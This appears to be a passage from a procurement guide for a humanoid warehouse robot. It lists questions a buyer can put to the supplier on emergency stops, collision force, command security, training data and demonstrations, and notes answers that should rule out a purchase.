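| Question | Answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|
| What happens if someone presses stop while the robot is on one foot with a full bin? | The motors lose power, or the supplier has tested only with empty hands |
| How often does the whole stop fail, from the button to a robot standing still? | A certificate for the button or light curtain, offered as if it covered the robot |
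| How close may people stand? | A distance that ignores a fall or the longest delay the watchdog allows |
| How hard does the robot hit with a full bin and outstretched arms? | No measurements |
| Who can send it commands, and how does it identify them? | Anyone on the same network or in radio range can |
| Which known flaws remain in the delivered firmware? | No list, or no commitment to security updates for the robot's working life |
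| Who trained the policy, and on whose data? | The supplier does not know |
| What falls, injuries and unexpected movements have customers reported? | The supplier does not collect reports, or refuses to disclose them |
| Where does this model do the same job beside people without a fence? | A claimed site that the buyer may not visit |
| What must an operator know? | Only how to use the remote control |
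| May we test the robot at our site before we pay? | No |

If a supplier reports 30 stops without a fall, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, or about one fall per shift. The buyer should ask for the total number of attempts, including those that engineers discarded, and whether the robot carried a load.

During a demonstration, the buyer should choose where the bins go and move one after the robot has started. Someone should also check whether a person is steering the robot from another room. Remote operation can be legitimate, but a demonstration that depends on it doesn't show that the VLA can do the job. If the supplier says the robot's network connection only carries data to a computer running the model, the buyer can ask to see that computer and who is using it.

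A supplier may honestly answer that nobody has established the failure rate of the whole stop function, or that no customer yet runs the robot beside people without a fence. Either answer rules out the planned bench beside the rack, but the company could still buy the robot for a fenced area, with workers more than 2 metres from anywhere it can walk. The company should not buy the robot for either use if the supplier conceals injuries, refuses a site test or will not commit to fixing security flaws, because the technician still has to go inside the fence.
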